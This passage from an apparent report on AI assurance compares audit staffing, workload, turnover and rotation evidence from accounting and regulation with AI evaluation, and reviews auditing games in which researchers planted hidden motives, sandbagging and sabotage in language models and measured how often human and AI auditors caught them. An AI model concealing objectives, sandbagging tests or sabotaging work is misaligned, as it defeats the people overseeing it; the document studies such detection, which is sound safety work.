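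The remedy with the best support in accounting is to do more of the work early. Suppose six testers need one 40-hour week, or 240 hours in total, to examine one system. If two developers deliver their final models on the same Monday and want results by Friday, the team needs 480 hours, and even 60-hour weeks would supply only 360. But if the testers can do half of the work on each system before the final model arrives, the remaining work on both fits into a normal week. Half is a plausible share, since the Korean auditors did about two-thirds of their work before the year-end.

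Ahead of time, testers could build and debug the test environments, read old incident logs, interview the people who approve launches, and run the full set of tests on an earlier version of the model. Results from the earlier version may not hold for the final one, so the testers would have to repeat at least the most important tests. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, has questioned how well early audit tests hold up when auditors extend the results to year-end, and an AI model can change more in its last month of training than a company's accounts do. Early work also requires early access, which the evaluator cannot arrange alone.

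Limiting how many jobs people work on at once should also help in AI oversight. Newton recommends scheduling junior auditors to work on fewer clients at the same time, and the case for this may be stronger in AI because each developer has its own tools, log formats and ways of describing its safeguards. An evaluator could assign each junior tester to only one system during that system's final week of testing. If the launch were delayed, the tester could do early work on the next system instead of sitting idle. Experienced testers are harder to reserve for one system because every team wants them, but the Korean results suggest protecting their hours first when deadlines clash.

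Managers can also limit how much one person reads in a day. The Counter, a food news site, reports that Ibanez and Toffel suggest capping the number of inspections per day. One transcript may take an AI evaluator two minutes and another an hour, so a cap on hours of close reading could work better than a cap on the number of transcripts. The hardest transcripts should probably come first, while the evaluator is fresh.

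Some firms have tried removing time budgets. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a pilot at a large regional accounting firm where auditors stopped tracking billable hours. The 21 auditors surveyed felt freer to gather extra evidence, and they finished their audits just as promptly. But they still worked as many hours as before, and the researchers did not measure whether the auditors found more errors. Removing the budget may keep a tester from closing a suspicious log just because her budgeted time has run out, but it gives her no more time when the launch date is fixed.

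All of these limits cost money or cause delays. An evaluator that refuses a third simultaneous job loses the fee, and the developer may go to a competitor that accepts it. To deal with this, a contract could set a minimum number of testing hours and let the evaluator postpone its report if the final model arrives late.

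## How turnover affects detection

Even if a contract guarantees a number of testing hours, the person who knows the system may leave before working them. Joshua Khavis, an accounting researcher at the University at Buffalo, told Richter (2025) that turnover at accounting firms "can easily exceed 20% per year". At 20%, if people leave independently of one another, a team of five has about a one-in-three chance of keeping all its members for a year (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

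Christensen and colleagues found that audits were better when more of the team had worked on the client the year before. But auditors who move to another client at the same firm can still answer colleagues' questions, which they usually can't do after resigning.

### What leaves with a person

Suppose the tester who knew about the truncated log files takes another job before the next audit of the coding agent. Her replacement receives a file of her tests, results and conclusions. He cannot learn from it which engineer answers questions candidly, or that a server missing from the official documentation holds a second set of logs.

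The new overseer also doesn't know about his predecessor's doubts. Last year a senior researcher at the developer gave her an explanation for 12 failed runs that she only half believed. The deadline was close, so she accepted it and meant to come back to it. The entry in the file is "failed runs explained by developer", which gives her replacement no reason to ask again.

Some departures should improve detection, though. The person leaving may have been careless or too friendly with the developer, and a newcomer may notice problems that their predecessor stopped seeing years ago. It is therefore unclear in advance whether an organisation with more turnover will miss more problems.

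### Audit offices that lose more people

Audit firms rarely publish how many people leave, so researchers use online career profiles to measure turnover. *Audit-Employee Turnover, Audit Delivery, and Auditor-Client Realignment* (Khavis and Szerwo, 2025) covers individual offices of 20 large US accounting firms between 2010 and 2017. Audits from offices with higher turnover cost more, finished later, and were less thorough and of lower quality. The effect varied with the rank of the people who left and the time of year. Clients of these offices were also more likely to change auditors, and tended to choose one with lower turnover.

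An earlier version of the study covered 412 offices and 4,825 clients. Biddle says in *High turnover leads to more expensive, lower quality audits* that offices with high turnover charged more but spent less time on each audit. If the main problem were that newcomers take time to learn about the client, the hours should go up. The drop in hours suggests that these offices lacked people to do the work, in which case part of the harm from turnover comes from workload.

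An early version of *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* found similar results using more than 65,000 résumés from the job site Indeed. Clients of offices with higher turnover were more likely to restate their accounts, and the offices were more likely to miss serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Most of the harm came from departures of auditors with four to eight years' experience. Auditors start to run engagements at roughly this stage, so the result fits the finding by Aobdia and colleagues that middle managers matter more than partners.

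The harm was also greater when the firm had audited the client for a long time, perhaps because the firm had more knowledge to lose. It was greater for less important clients too, probably because an office short of people protects its biggest accounts first.

In a later version, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2022) used the résumés of more than 106,000 Big Four auditors. Most of the harm fell on complex clients and on those whose value lay largely in intangible assets such as patents and software. Clients that resembled the office's other clients suffered less, presumably because the remaining staff already understood that kind of business. The published version (2024) still reports the link with restatements, but its abstract no longer mentions the result on internal controls, which may be the less reliable of the two.

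### Outside jobs as a cause of turnover and a distraction

An office may lose people because its audits are going badly. A client's chaotic accounts, for example, can cause both resignations and missed errors. Ma and colleagues therefore used outside job opportunities as an instrument for turnover, reasoning that a good local job market draws auditors away regardless of the state of their clients' accounts.

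The instrument is valid only if outside jobs affect audits solely by making people leave, and there is evidence that they also affect audits in other ways. Ege, Kim and Wang (2024), in *Auditor distraction*, counted job advertisements in US cities that asked for experience in public accounting and came from employers outside the audit industry. Misstatements were more common in cities with more of these advertisements during the busy season. Kim told George Mason University that auditors may be talking to recruiters or filling in applications, and that even those who do neither may lose motivation. If so, an estimate that attributes the whole effect of outside jobs to departures will overstate the effect of turnover.

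The distraction effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in advertisements made a restatement 3.6 to 4.3 percent more likely. If 5 percent of accounts would otherwise need restating, that increase would raise the share to about 5.2 percent. But advertisements can vary widely from year to year. In the New York area, they fell by 30 percent between 2017 and 2018 and rose by 49 percent the next year.

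Another possible explanation is that companies advertise for accountants when they are short of them, so the clients' own accounts get worse at the same time as their auditors are looking at job advertisements. *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) reports evidence that losing accounting staff can harm a company's financial reporting. Two of Ege and colleagues' other results make it less likely that this fully explains the link. The link was strongest for advertisements from companies that are not publicly traded, which were not the companies restating their accounts. It was also weaker where the audit firm had given large pay rises before the busy season, which should not affect the client's bookkeeping.

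### Which departures do harm

*Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used LinkedIn profiles of 200,708 Big Four auditors to study why turnover matters. Misstatements were more common among clients of offices with higher turnover, and the result was driven by voluntary departures and departures in the busy season. The effect was larger when the leavers were experienced and skilled and when the office had little industry expertise, which suggests that lost knowledge is part of the reason. It was also concentrated in offices with more complex clients and more clients with early filing deadlines, so workload probably contributes too.

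Studies based on résumés usually have to infer whether someone resigned or was dismissed. Belgian audit firms, however, had to report how many people they employed, hired and lost, and why people left. IÉSEG's *researchers study impact of audit employee turnover in a private company setting* describes how Kerckhofs and colleagues used these reports from 27 firms between 2009 and 2017. Most of the firms' clients were private companies, whose auditors face less risk of lawsuits and less regulatory scrutiny.

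Audit quality fell as turnover rose. Voluntary departures and abnormally high turnover accounted for the decline. Dismissals did no harm and may have been associated with better audits. The simplest explanation is that firms dismiss people who do poor work, while many of the people who resign are ones the firm would have liked to keep.

The harm was smaller in firms that replaced leavers quickly and in those with more partners per employee. A new recruit knows nothing about the client, so if replacing leavers quickly helps, some of the harm must come from the vacancy itself. Hu and colleagues also found that offices that responded to turnover by hiring, or by adjusting pay and promotion, did better audits afterwards. This suggests that the link is not only due to well-run firms both hiring faster and doing better audits.

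Dismissals are probably harmless only if the firm fills the vacancies. A firm that removes its weakest tenth and hires nobody has fewer people to finish the same audits. Eutsler (2016), in *Under-Researched Areas of Audit Quality*, studied the size of the top 100 US accounting firms between 1991 and 2014 and found lower audit quality where firms had reduced their number of partners or staff since the previous year.

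### The departures of 2021

In 2021, unusually large numbers of Americans left their jobs, mostly for reasons unrelated to auditing. In *Navigating Auditor Turnover*, Abramova, Hann and colleagues (2025) used this "Great Resignation" to study how audit firms respond to a sudden loss of staff. They followed 117,303 junior auditors at the 25 largest US firms from 2016 to 2024. On average, 14.6 percent left each year, with a sharp jump in 2021. About half of each year's recruits left within three years.

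Firms responded by promoting people early. Junior auditors normally become seniors after two or three years, but many who started in 2020 were promoted in their second year. The 2020 starters as a whole were 8.6 percent less likely to leave in their third year than earlier groups. But auditors who were promoted early were less likely than their colleagues to leave in the second year and more likely to leave in the third. Many went to corporate accounting jobs. The new title may have made them more attractive to other employers, or the firms may have promoted the people who already had the best prospects elsewhere.

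Abramova and colleagues did not measure audit quality, but their figures show how early departures reduce the number of experienced auditors later. Of every 100 recruits, about 50 remain after three years. If those 50 then leave at the average junior rate, about 31 will remain after six years. That is the middle of the four-to-eight-year experience band whose departures did the most damage in the early résumé study. A firm that loses many second-year auditors at once may therefore be most affected several years later, when it needs managers.

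### The case for fresh eyes

Someone who checks the same organisation every year may stop questioning what she once accepted, or may not want to admit that she overlooked something last time. A newcomer has neither problem but knows less about the organisation.

Replacing an experienced tester with a newcomer is a good idea when the experienced tester has left a large backlog of flaws she cannot see. Suppose a system has ten new flaws, of which she would find seven and the newcomer five. It also has six old flaws that she will never notice, and the newcomer would notice half of them. The newcomer then finds eight flaws in total, against her seven. If only two old flaws had built up, perhaps because the previous tester was replaced just a year ago, the newcomer would find six and she would still find seven, so replacing her would reduce the number of flaws found.

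Inspections of medical device factories suggest that such a backlog can build up. Ball, Siemsen and Shah compared 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 product recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The outcome of an inspector's first visit to a plant predicted the risk of later recalls well, Ball says in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The outcomes of the same inspector's return visits predicted it much less well. The risk of recalls also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspector concluded.

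Ball suspects that inspectors become complacent. Plant managers may also learn what a particular inspector looks for and fix only that, in which case her later reports would be less informative even if she stayed alert. Either explanation supports rotating inspectors. The researchers estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent, but they projected this from past inspections and did not test it in a trial. Short and colleagues similarly found that factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when a team member had been there before.

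Financial auditing has the most data on how turnover affects detection, because US rules require the engagement partner and the quality reviewer of a listed company to step down after five years and stay away for another five. Gipper and colleagues studied 3,852 changes of engagement partner, 62 percent of them at the five-year limit. They compared audits of the same client in different years of a partner's term, using accruals, restatements, opinions on internal controls, and findings from PCAOB and internal inspections.

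On average, audit quality did not decline over the five years, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07 percent of a company's assets. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change of partner, which may mean that new partners were uncovering old errors. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study, still reports little support for a fresh-look benefit.

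Audit firms work hard to make a change of partner smooth. At large and complex clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year while that partner's own hours fell, which suggests the successor was already "shadowing" the audit. At smaller clients, the new partner worked extra hours in the first year instead. Fees fell that year, so the firm absorbed the cost and recovered it later.

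The rest of the team usually stays when the partner changes. Partners work few of the hours, and if the managers keep choosing the same tests, a new partner mostly sees what the last one saw. Gipper and colleagues could check this by looking at bigger changes.

| Who changed | Signs of a fresh look | Signs of disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement partner only, on average | More announced restatements in the first two years | More hours and a lower fee in the first year |
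| Engagement partner together with the quality reviewer or a senior manager | More announced restatements, and more justified warnings about internal controls | More hours and lower fees, but less so than with a new audit firm |
| The whole audit firm | More justified warnings about internal controls | Many more hours, much lower fees and more PCAOB inspection findings |

A warning counts as justified here if the company later restated its accounts for the same year. The last row is the most informative because it shows both a benefit and a drawback. New auditors noticed weak controls more often, but PCAOB inspectors also found gaps in their evidence more often.

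Evidence from these bigger changes needs more caution than evidence from the five-year rotations, because nobody imposes the changes on a fixed date. A company may change auditors because its accounts are in trouble. When teams changed together, companies also restated more of the accounts that the new team had approved. Gipper and colleagues consider this consistent with a fresh look, but it could equally mean that the new team missed errors that somebody found later.

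Gipper and colleagues list other studies of partner rotation, some of which found better audits afterward, some worse and some no change. Their own result may hold only in the United States, where lawsuits and inspections give partners other reasons to stay vigilant. It may also hold only for terms as short as five years, so it does not show that an auditor could safely stay for 15 years.

### A bank supervisor that lost most of its staff

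In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, a US bank supervisor, lost nearly all its staff at once when it moved to Dallas. Turnover is usually more gradual, and an office usually has some influence over who leaves. Here the cause was unrelated to the institutions being supervised. Texans had campaigned for the move since the 1950s, and the official reason for it was better transport links. The bank oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Thrifts mainly took deposits and lent money for homes.

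The move took place within months of its approval, and the relocation packages were poor. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Almost everyone who stayed was a clerk or a low-level assistant. The two remaining field supervisors split the district, taking roughly 250 thrifts each, and nobody could quickly train replacements. Later in the decade, people in the industry considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum.

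Thrifts also had examiners, who checked the books but had no authority to demand changes. Most of them worked for the head office in Washington, and fewer of them resigned. Examinations per thrift still fell by 28 percent, and many lasted part of a day instead of several days. The share of examiners who were trainees was about twice the national figure.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared how the district's federally chartered thrifts changed with how similar thrifts changed elsewhere, under the same rules but without losing their supervisors. After the move, risky property lending and related investments as a share of assets rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster and used accounting devices to look better capitalised than they were.

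Two comparisons suggest that the loss of supervisory staff, rather than the oil boom and bust in Texas and its neighbours, caused thrifts to take more risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, took more risk than those in Missouri, which had equally little and a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the district, which shared its economy but had other supervisors, showed no such change. This is considerably stronger evidence of causation than anything in the résumé studies.

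Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 more failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive because it assumes that the link between risky assets and failure was the same in this district as in others. Supervisors were also slow to close thrifts that were already insolvent. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as others to have been short of capital a year earlier, which is close to a direct measure of problems that nobody caught or acted on.

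In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. For many thrifts it was the first full examination in two or three years, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020). Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, the staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, and the growth in risky lending stopped.

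The visitors knew only what was on paper about the individual thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche think the visitors might have achieved more with local knowledge, but they evidently achieved a lot without it. When problems are as blatant as these were, having enough competent people seems to matter more than having someone who knows the place. Two supervisors could not have watched 500 thrifts even if they had known every one for years, so the episode is better evidence about the effect of having too few supervisors than about the effect of losing their knowledge.

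The thrifts took more risk because fewer people were watching them. The audit risk model leaves out this effect because it treats a company's own risks as independent of the auditor. In the PCAOB's worked example, audit risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent if the auditor misses twice as many misstatements. If the company also notices and becomes careless, so that its own checks fail 60 percent of the time instead of 50, audit risk rises to 12 percent.

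### Turnover in AI assurance

AI evaluators probably lose more than accountants do when an experienced person leaves, because less of their work follows a standard. Only one person may know which settings make a test environment crash, which prompts reveal a hidden ability and which approaches have already failed. If 20 percent of staff leave each year, there is a 49 percent chance that this person will have left within three years. If two people have the same knowledge and leave independently, the chance that both will have left is 24 percent.

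Evaluators can use shadowing, with a second person learning the work before the first one resigns. A written list of open doubts would also help, especially if it includes explanations a tester accepted but did not believe. Common test environments and log formats across developers should reduce the loss when a tester leaves, if the résumé study is right that clients suffer less when they resemble others the office knows. Testers should also write down how each developer makes its decisions, since that information goes out of date more slowly than technical details.

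Many people who leave an evaluator may join the companies it checks, because much of the demand for their skills is there. A tester who joins a developer knows which tests her old employer runs and, more usefully, which it never runs. Even if everyone acts in good faith, engineers who know the tests will tend to fix what the tests measure, which makes the outside evaluator more likely to miss a remaining problem. But the tester may also make the developer's own safety work much better, so that the developer is less likely to leave such a problem unfixed.

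Most evaluators can't match AI companies' salaries, so they should plan on losing staff. Ege and colleagues' results suggest that an employee's attention may drift before she leaves. An evaluator could ask staff to disclose when they start job talks with a developer and take them off that developer's audit, though people may hide the talks if they expect a penalty. Paying a bonus at the end of each testing period might at least persuade staff not to resign partway through.

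An outside auditor should also ask who has left the developer's in-house safety team. Research that Richter reports suggests that turnover among a company's accountants is an early sign of bad accounts. Resignations from a safety team may similarly be an early sign of weak internal checks. The auditor could then do more testing in the areas where those people worked.

Familiarity is a bigger concern when an evaluator's employee works inside an AI company for months or years, as an embedded assessor does. The five-year limit in accounting is a poor guide to how long an assessor should stay. The median engagement partner spends 293 hours a year on a client, or about 1,465 hours over a full five-year term. An assessor working 40 hours a week reaches that total in about 37 weeks. Hours are a crude measure of closeness, and a partner does not spend all of them with the client, but an assessor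 could easily know the staff better after one year than a partner does after five.

Replacing all the assessors at once would lose their knowledge of where to find the evidence. With two assessors, the evaluator could replace one each year, so that the one who stays remembers last year's doubts while the new one has never heard the developer's explanations. A colleague who has not worked inside the company could also read a sample of the raw logs before seeing the assessors' conclusions.

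The evaluator should fix the dates of these changes in advance. Gipper and colleagues found that 38 percent of partner changes within audit firms came before the five-year limit. Early changes with no obvious explanation, such as a retirement or promotion, were more likely after a restatement, a warning about internal controls or a PCAOB finding. Some of these partners had probably done poor work, but a client can also press for a new partner after a disagreement. A developer that could ask for a new assessor at any time might do so just when the current one had found a problem.

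## Tests in which teams searched AI models for planted flaws

It is hard to tell whether a new assessor finds more flaws than a familiar one when nobody knows how many a model has. Researchers who plant the flaws themselves can measure what share each team finds. If some of the models have no planted flaw, the researchers can also count false alarms.

In these tests, which AI researchers call auditing games, a red team plants a flaw in a model and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. Auditing games come closest to direct evidence about staffing in AI assurance, though most of their organisers wanted to compare tools rather than people.

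### A model with a hidden motive

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the game that most later ones build on. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit mistakes in its reward model, a second AI model that scores answers during training. They fed it invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it not to admit what it was doing. The trained model had dozens of odd habits. It put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). To win, a team had to find the single motive behind these habits.

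Four teams of researchers each had up to three days to find a motive planted in a model. Three teams could search the training data and examine the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and all three found the motive. They read the training data, probed the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the motive.

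Three of the four teams succeeded, which suggests a detection rate of 75 percent, but with so few teams the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 percent. The game included no models without planted flaws, so it could not measure how often such teams raise false alarms.

The game alone is weak evidence that the fourth team lost because of its poor access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

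Later work makes the obvious reading more likely. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar model built on Llama, and simple methods that only involved talking to it did not reveal its objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the original challenge and found that tools for searching the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internals were key to winning. When Anthropic removed the training data, the auditor won less than 3 percent of the time with older tools and 12 to 15 percent of the time with a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain text. That comparison changed the tools but kept the same auditor, which the game with four human teams could not do.

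The original game shows very little about how staffing and expertise affect oversight. Every team consisted of researchers, so there were no novices for comparison, and nobody varied the hours or the mix of seniority levels. At most, the fourth team's failure suggests that skilled people cannot easily make up for missing access.

### What extra hours bought

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. A blue team of three or four people examined five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. Some of the models had distracting quirks, such as using double negatives. The institute says that the blue team and the opposing team were both made up of its own staff.

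After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended releasing one of the two sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, which can bring out hidden abilities. It ended with two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

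More time might have helped a good deal at that point. The team did not get to retraining one of the harmless models or applying its best method to two of the tests. Taylor and colleagues did some of this work afterwards and think it would probably have cleared that model and exposed the second sandbagger, raising the score to four out of five. But they already knew the answers, and a team that didn't know them might have misread the same results.

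In contrast, the first 160 hours produced very little, because the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the red team had prepared for both. Extra hours seem to help a team much more when it has a method that works. But the second phase changed both the hours and the methods, so it is impossible to tell from this game how much each contributed.

In a game at Anthropic, one person did far better in far less time. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

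The tests differed in difficulty, which could easily explain the whole gap in results, so they don't show that one expert with two hours is better than a team with 240 hours. The sabotaging models at Anthropic had no training in concealment, and the intentions of some were explicit in their reasoning. The sandbagging models in the British game closely imitated a weaker model. Differences in difficulty can also make senior-heavy audit teams look worse than junior-heavy ones.

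Measuring the same people on the same task at different times avoids this problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions containing 33 planted flaws. They recruited 25 auditors, who completed 104 audits, each of a single version. Auditors had the full record of the work, AI assistants, as much computing power as they wanted and, in most cases, two AI-written audits. They had 90 minutes of active time per audit and reported their conclusions every 30 minutes.

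The auditors did badly. In their final ratings, they judged sabotage at least 50 percent likely in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and in 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones. Their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. Across 155 pairings of an auditor with a planted flaw, the auditor fully identified the flaw in 17 percent.

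| Time spent | Flaws fully identified (of 155 chances) | Flaws missed entirely | Chance of rating a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 22 | 122 | 51% |
| 60 minutes | 27 | 120 | 56% |
| 90 minutes | 27 | 114 | 59% |

Someone who guessed would get 50 percent in the last column. The rise from 51 to 59 percent is weak evidence of a real increase, since the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 24.

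Of the 22 flaws that auditors had fully identified after half an hour, only 13 still counted as fully identified at the end. Inconsistent grading may explain part of this drop, but some auditors probably abandoned a correct answer.

Splitting the time between people appeared to work better than giving it all to one person. Three separate 30-minute reports together scored 39 percent on the flaws that mattered most to a project's conclusion, while one 90-minute report scored 25 percent. A partial diagnosis earned half a point. One person who keeps looking tends to miss the same flaws again, which others working separately can catch.

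This calculation keeps the best diagnosis from each set of reports, but a real lead auditor would have to work out which one was best. The auditors' own confidence would help little, since their median confidence was 30 percent in suggestions that matched a planted flaw and 20 percent in those that did not. Shenoy and colleagues also made the comparison after the fact, using results from people who knew they had 90 minutes. Someone with only half an hour might have started differently.

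### Experts and beginners

The auditors in this study ranged from people with no background in machine learning to people with at least a year in the AI industry. Among the fifteen who had a score on the major flaws and filled in a questionnaire about their experience, neither machine learning experience nor AI safety experience was clearly related to how many of those flaws they found. The auditors also did not get better with practice, even though they learned the right answer after every audit.

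This is very weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Some of the experience categories contained only one or two people, and each person audited different projects. Shenoy and colleagues think that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better. Individuals seemed to differ. Among the 14 who completed at least three audits, the average error score ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, where lower is better and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. Some of this spread is luck, and nobody yet knows what the better auditors had in common.

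Experts also miss many errors in other kinds of checking. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. The reported rates cover only experts, so beginners might have done worse or just as well.

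Research on recognising AI-written text, summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), does compare people with different levels of experience. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. People who used language models every day for writing did much better and could point to the words that showed the text was AI-written.

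The finding about daily users comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which relied mostly on five expert readers and compared them with four non-experts in one experiment. Each experiment used 60 articles in pairs that shared a title, one written by a person and the other by AI. The pairing controls well for subject matter, but five readers are a small group to generalise from.

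Recognising who wrote a text is also easier to learn than recognising that an experiment was badly designed. An AI writing style recurs across thousands of texts, while each sabotaged project had a different flaw. This may be why familiarity helped the readers so much and practice helped the auditors so little. If so, testers would gain most from experience with flaws that recur, such as a test environment that crashes before the model can misbehave.

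### Human teams and automated auditors

In 2025, human teams still clearly outperformed AI agents. Bricken and colleagues found that their agent solved the hidden-motive game 13 percent of the time, whereas all three human teams with good access had solved it. The agent tended to stick with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

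If the agents' attempts had been independent, and the step that combined their findings had always picked the right answer, four agents with a 13 percent chance of success each would have reached 43 percent (1 − 0.87⁴). "Many" agents presumably means more than four, so probably either the agents tended to miss the same things or the combining step sometimes dropped the right answer.

An agent's success also depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Their agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best tool. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded 51 percent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 percent with the hardest.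 The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the models had learned them and learned to conceal them. The agent had ten guesses per attempt, so even the 22 percent figure is generous.

Some tools failed because the agent did not use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one particular tool, the agent never tried it. An organisation that buys good tools for its human testers could well find that they don't use them either.

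Bowman's success at Anthropic depended on a person checking the agent's work. The agent's overall report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always described the incriminating transcripts correctly one by one, but it left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An engagement partner who reads only what the manager passes on faces the same risk, and reading some of the raw material seems to be the remedy there too.

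By late 2026 the best models probably outperformed individual human auditors, at least on the sabotaged research projects. Shenoy and colleagues gave nine AI models the same projects, and the table shows how some of them scored on the major flaws. Scores in the second column are based on the better diagnosis of each flaw from two reports.

| Auditor | One report | Two reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
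| Humans with AI assistance | 25% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the audits supplied to the humans) | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 56% |

Unlike the humans, the AI models could not run experiments. The best models still did better than the humans, but with only ten projects, the difference is not quite statistically significant.

Human auditors who were given Claude Opus 4.8's reports and could add their own work scored no better than the reports alone. Of the results in the table, this one counts most against having a person review an AI system's findings. One of the reports fully identified a flaw that no human auditor mentioned, even in part. The human auditors did fully identify one flaw that no AI model found. But a human's report paired with one from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52 percent on the major flaws, slightly less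 than two Fable reports.

These auditors each worked alone and had 90 minutes, and many had modest experience. The human teams that found the hidden motive had up to three days. An experienced team with a few days might still beat the best models on the research projects, but nobody has tested this.

### An experiment on staffing itself

None of these games randomly assigned seniority, workload or continuity. Participants were volunteers or researchers at leading organisations, and there were very few teams. Detection rates may also differ in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs can leave traces that make a flaw easier to find than one that arises by accident. A red team that works hard to hide a flaw could make it harder to find.

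This affects comparisons between teams less, because every team searches for the same flaws. An experiment on staffing could therefore give many teams the same set of models and vary only who is on each team, how long they have and whether they know the developer.

An organiser can randomly choose which beginners work with an experienced lead, even though experience itself cannot be assigned at random. Suppose half of the two-person teams have two beginners and the other half pair a beginner with an experienced tester. Half the teams of each type get 20 person-hours and half get 60.

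Testing continuity takes two rounds. The organiser invents two developers, each with its own tools, log formats and staff to interview. In the first round, every team spends 20 person-hours on one developer's models. In the second, half the teams return to the same developer, which has updated its models, and the other half switch to the other one. All the teams then have the same amount of practice and differ only in what they know about the developer. The second round needs new flaws, because teams can't be tested on finding flaws they already know about. It should also include some clean models, so that a team cannot do well by suspecting every model.

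The number of teams depends on how big a difference the organiser wants to detect. If each team looks for one flaw, the number needed in each of two groups is roughly:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' detection rates, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If teams of beginners find a flaw 50 percent of the time and teams with an experienced lead find it 70 percent of the time, n is about 90 teams per group, or 180 in all.

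Planting several flaws for each team to find reduces this number, but the results for one team are not independent, since a team that finds one flaw is more likely to find the next. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, ten flaws provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Teams needed with one flaw each | Teams needed with ten flaws each |
| --- | --- | --- |
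| 50% and 60% | about 770 | about 215 |
| 50% and 70% | about 180 | about 50 |
| 50% and 80% | about 70 | about 20 |

All three comparisons can use the same teams, because half of the teams have an experienced lead, half have more hours and half know the developer. These factors combine in eight ways, so 56 teams would allow seven per combination, which is enough to detect a 20-point effect of any one factor. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, for example whether experience matters more when time is short, would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

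Fifty-six teams averaging 60 person-hours each over the two rounds would need 3,360 person-hours. That is about half the time it takes to audit the median US listed company, so the amount of labour is manageable. Finding the people is harder. Bricken and colleagues describe recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics as "near-impossible". This design would need 28 experienced testers and 84 beginners, which is more realistic than 56 teams of experts but would still take a large share of a small field.

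AI agents could stand in for some of the people, and Bricken and colleagues use them partly for this purpose, because an agent can restart the same game from scratch as often as the researchers like. Agents are a poor substitute for people in studies of staffing, since they do not tire as people do, resign, or hesitate to question a senior researcher. But the organiser could first test the planted flaws on agents and drop those so obvious or so well hidden that every team would get the same result.

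If recruiting experienced testers proves too slow, the organiser could start by varying only the time allowed. A trial with about 50 teams of beginners, some given 20 hours and others 60, would show whether tripling the time makes a large difference.

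## Who checks frontier AI today and how much time they have

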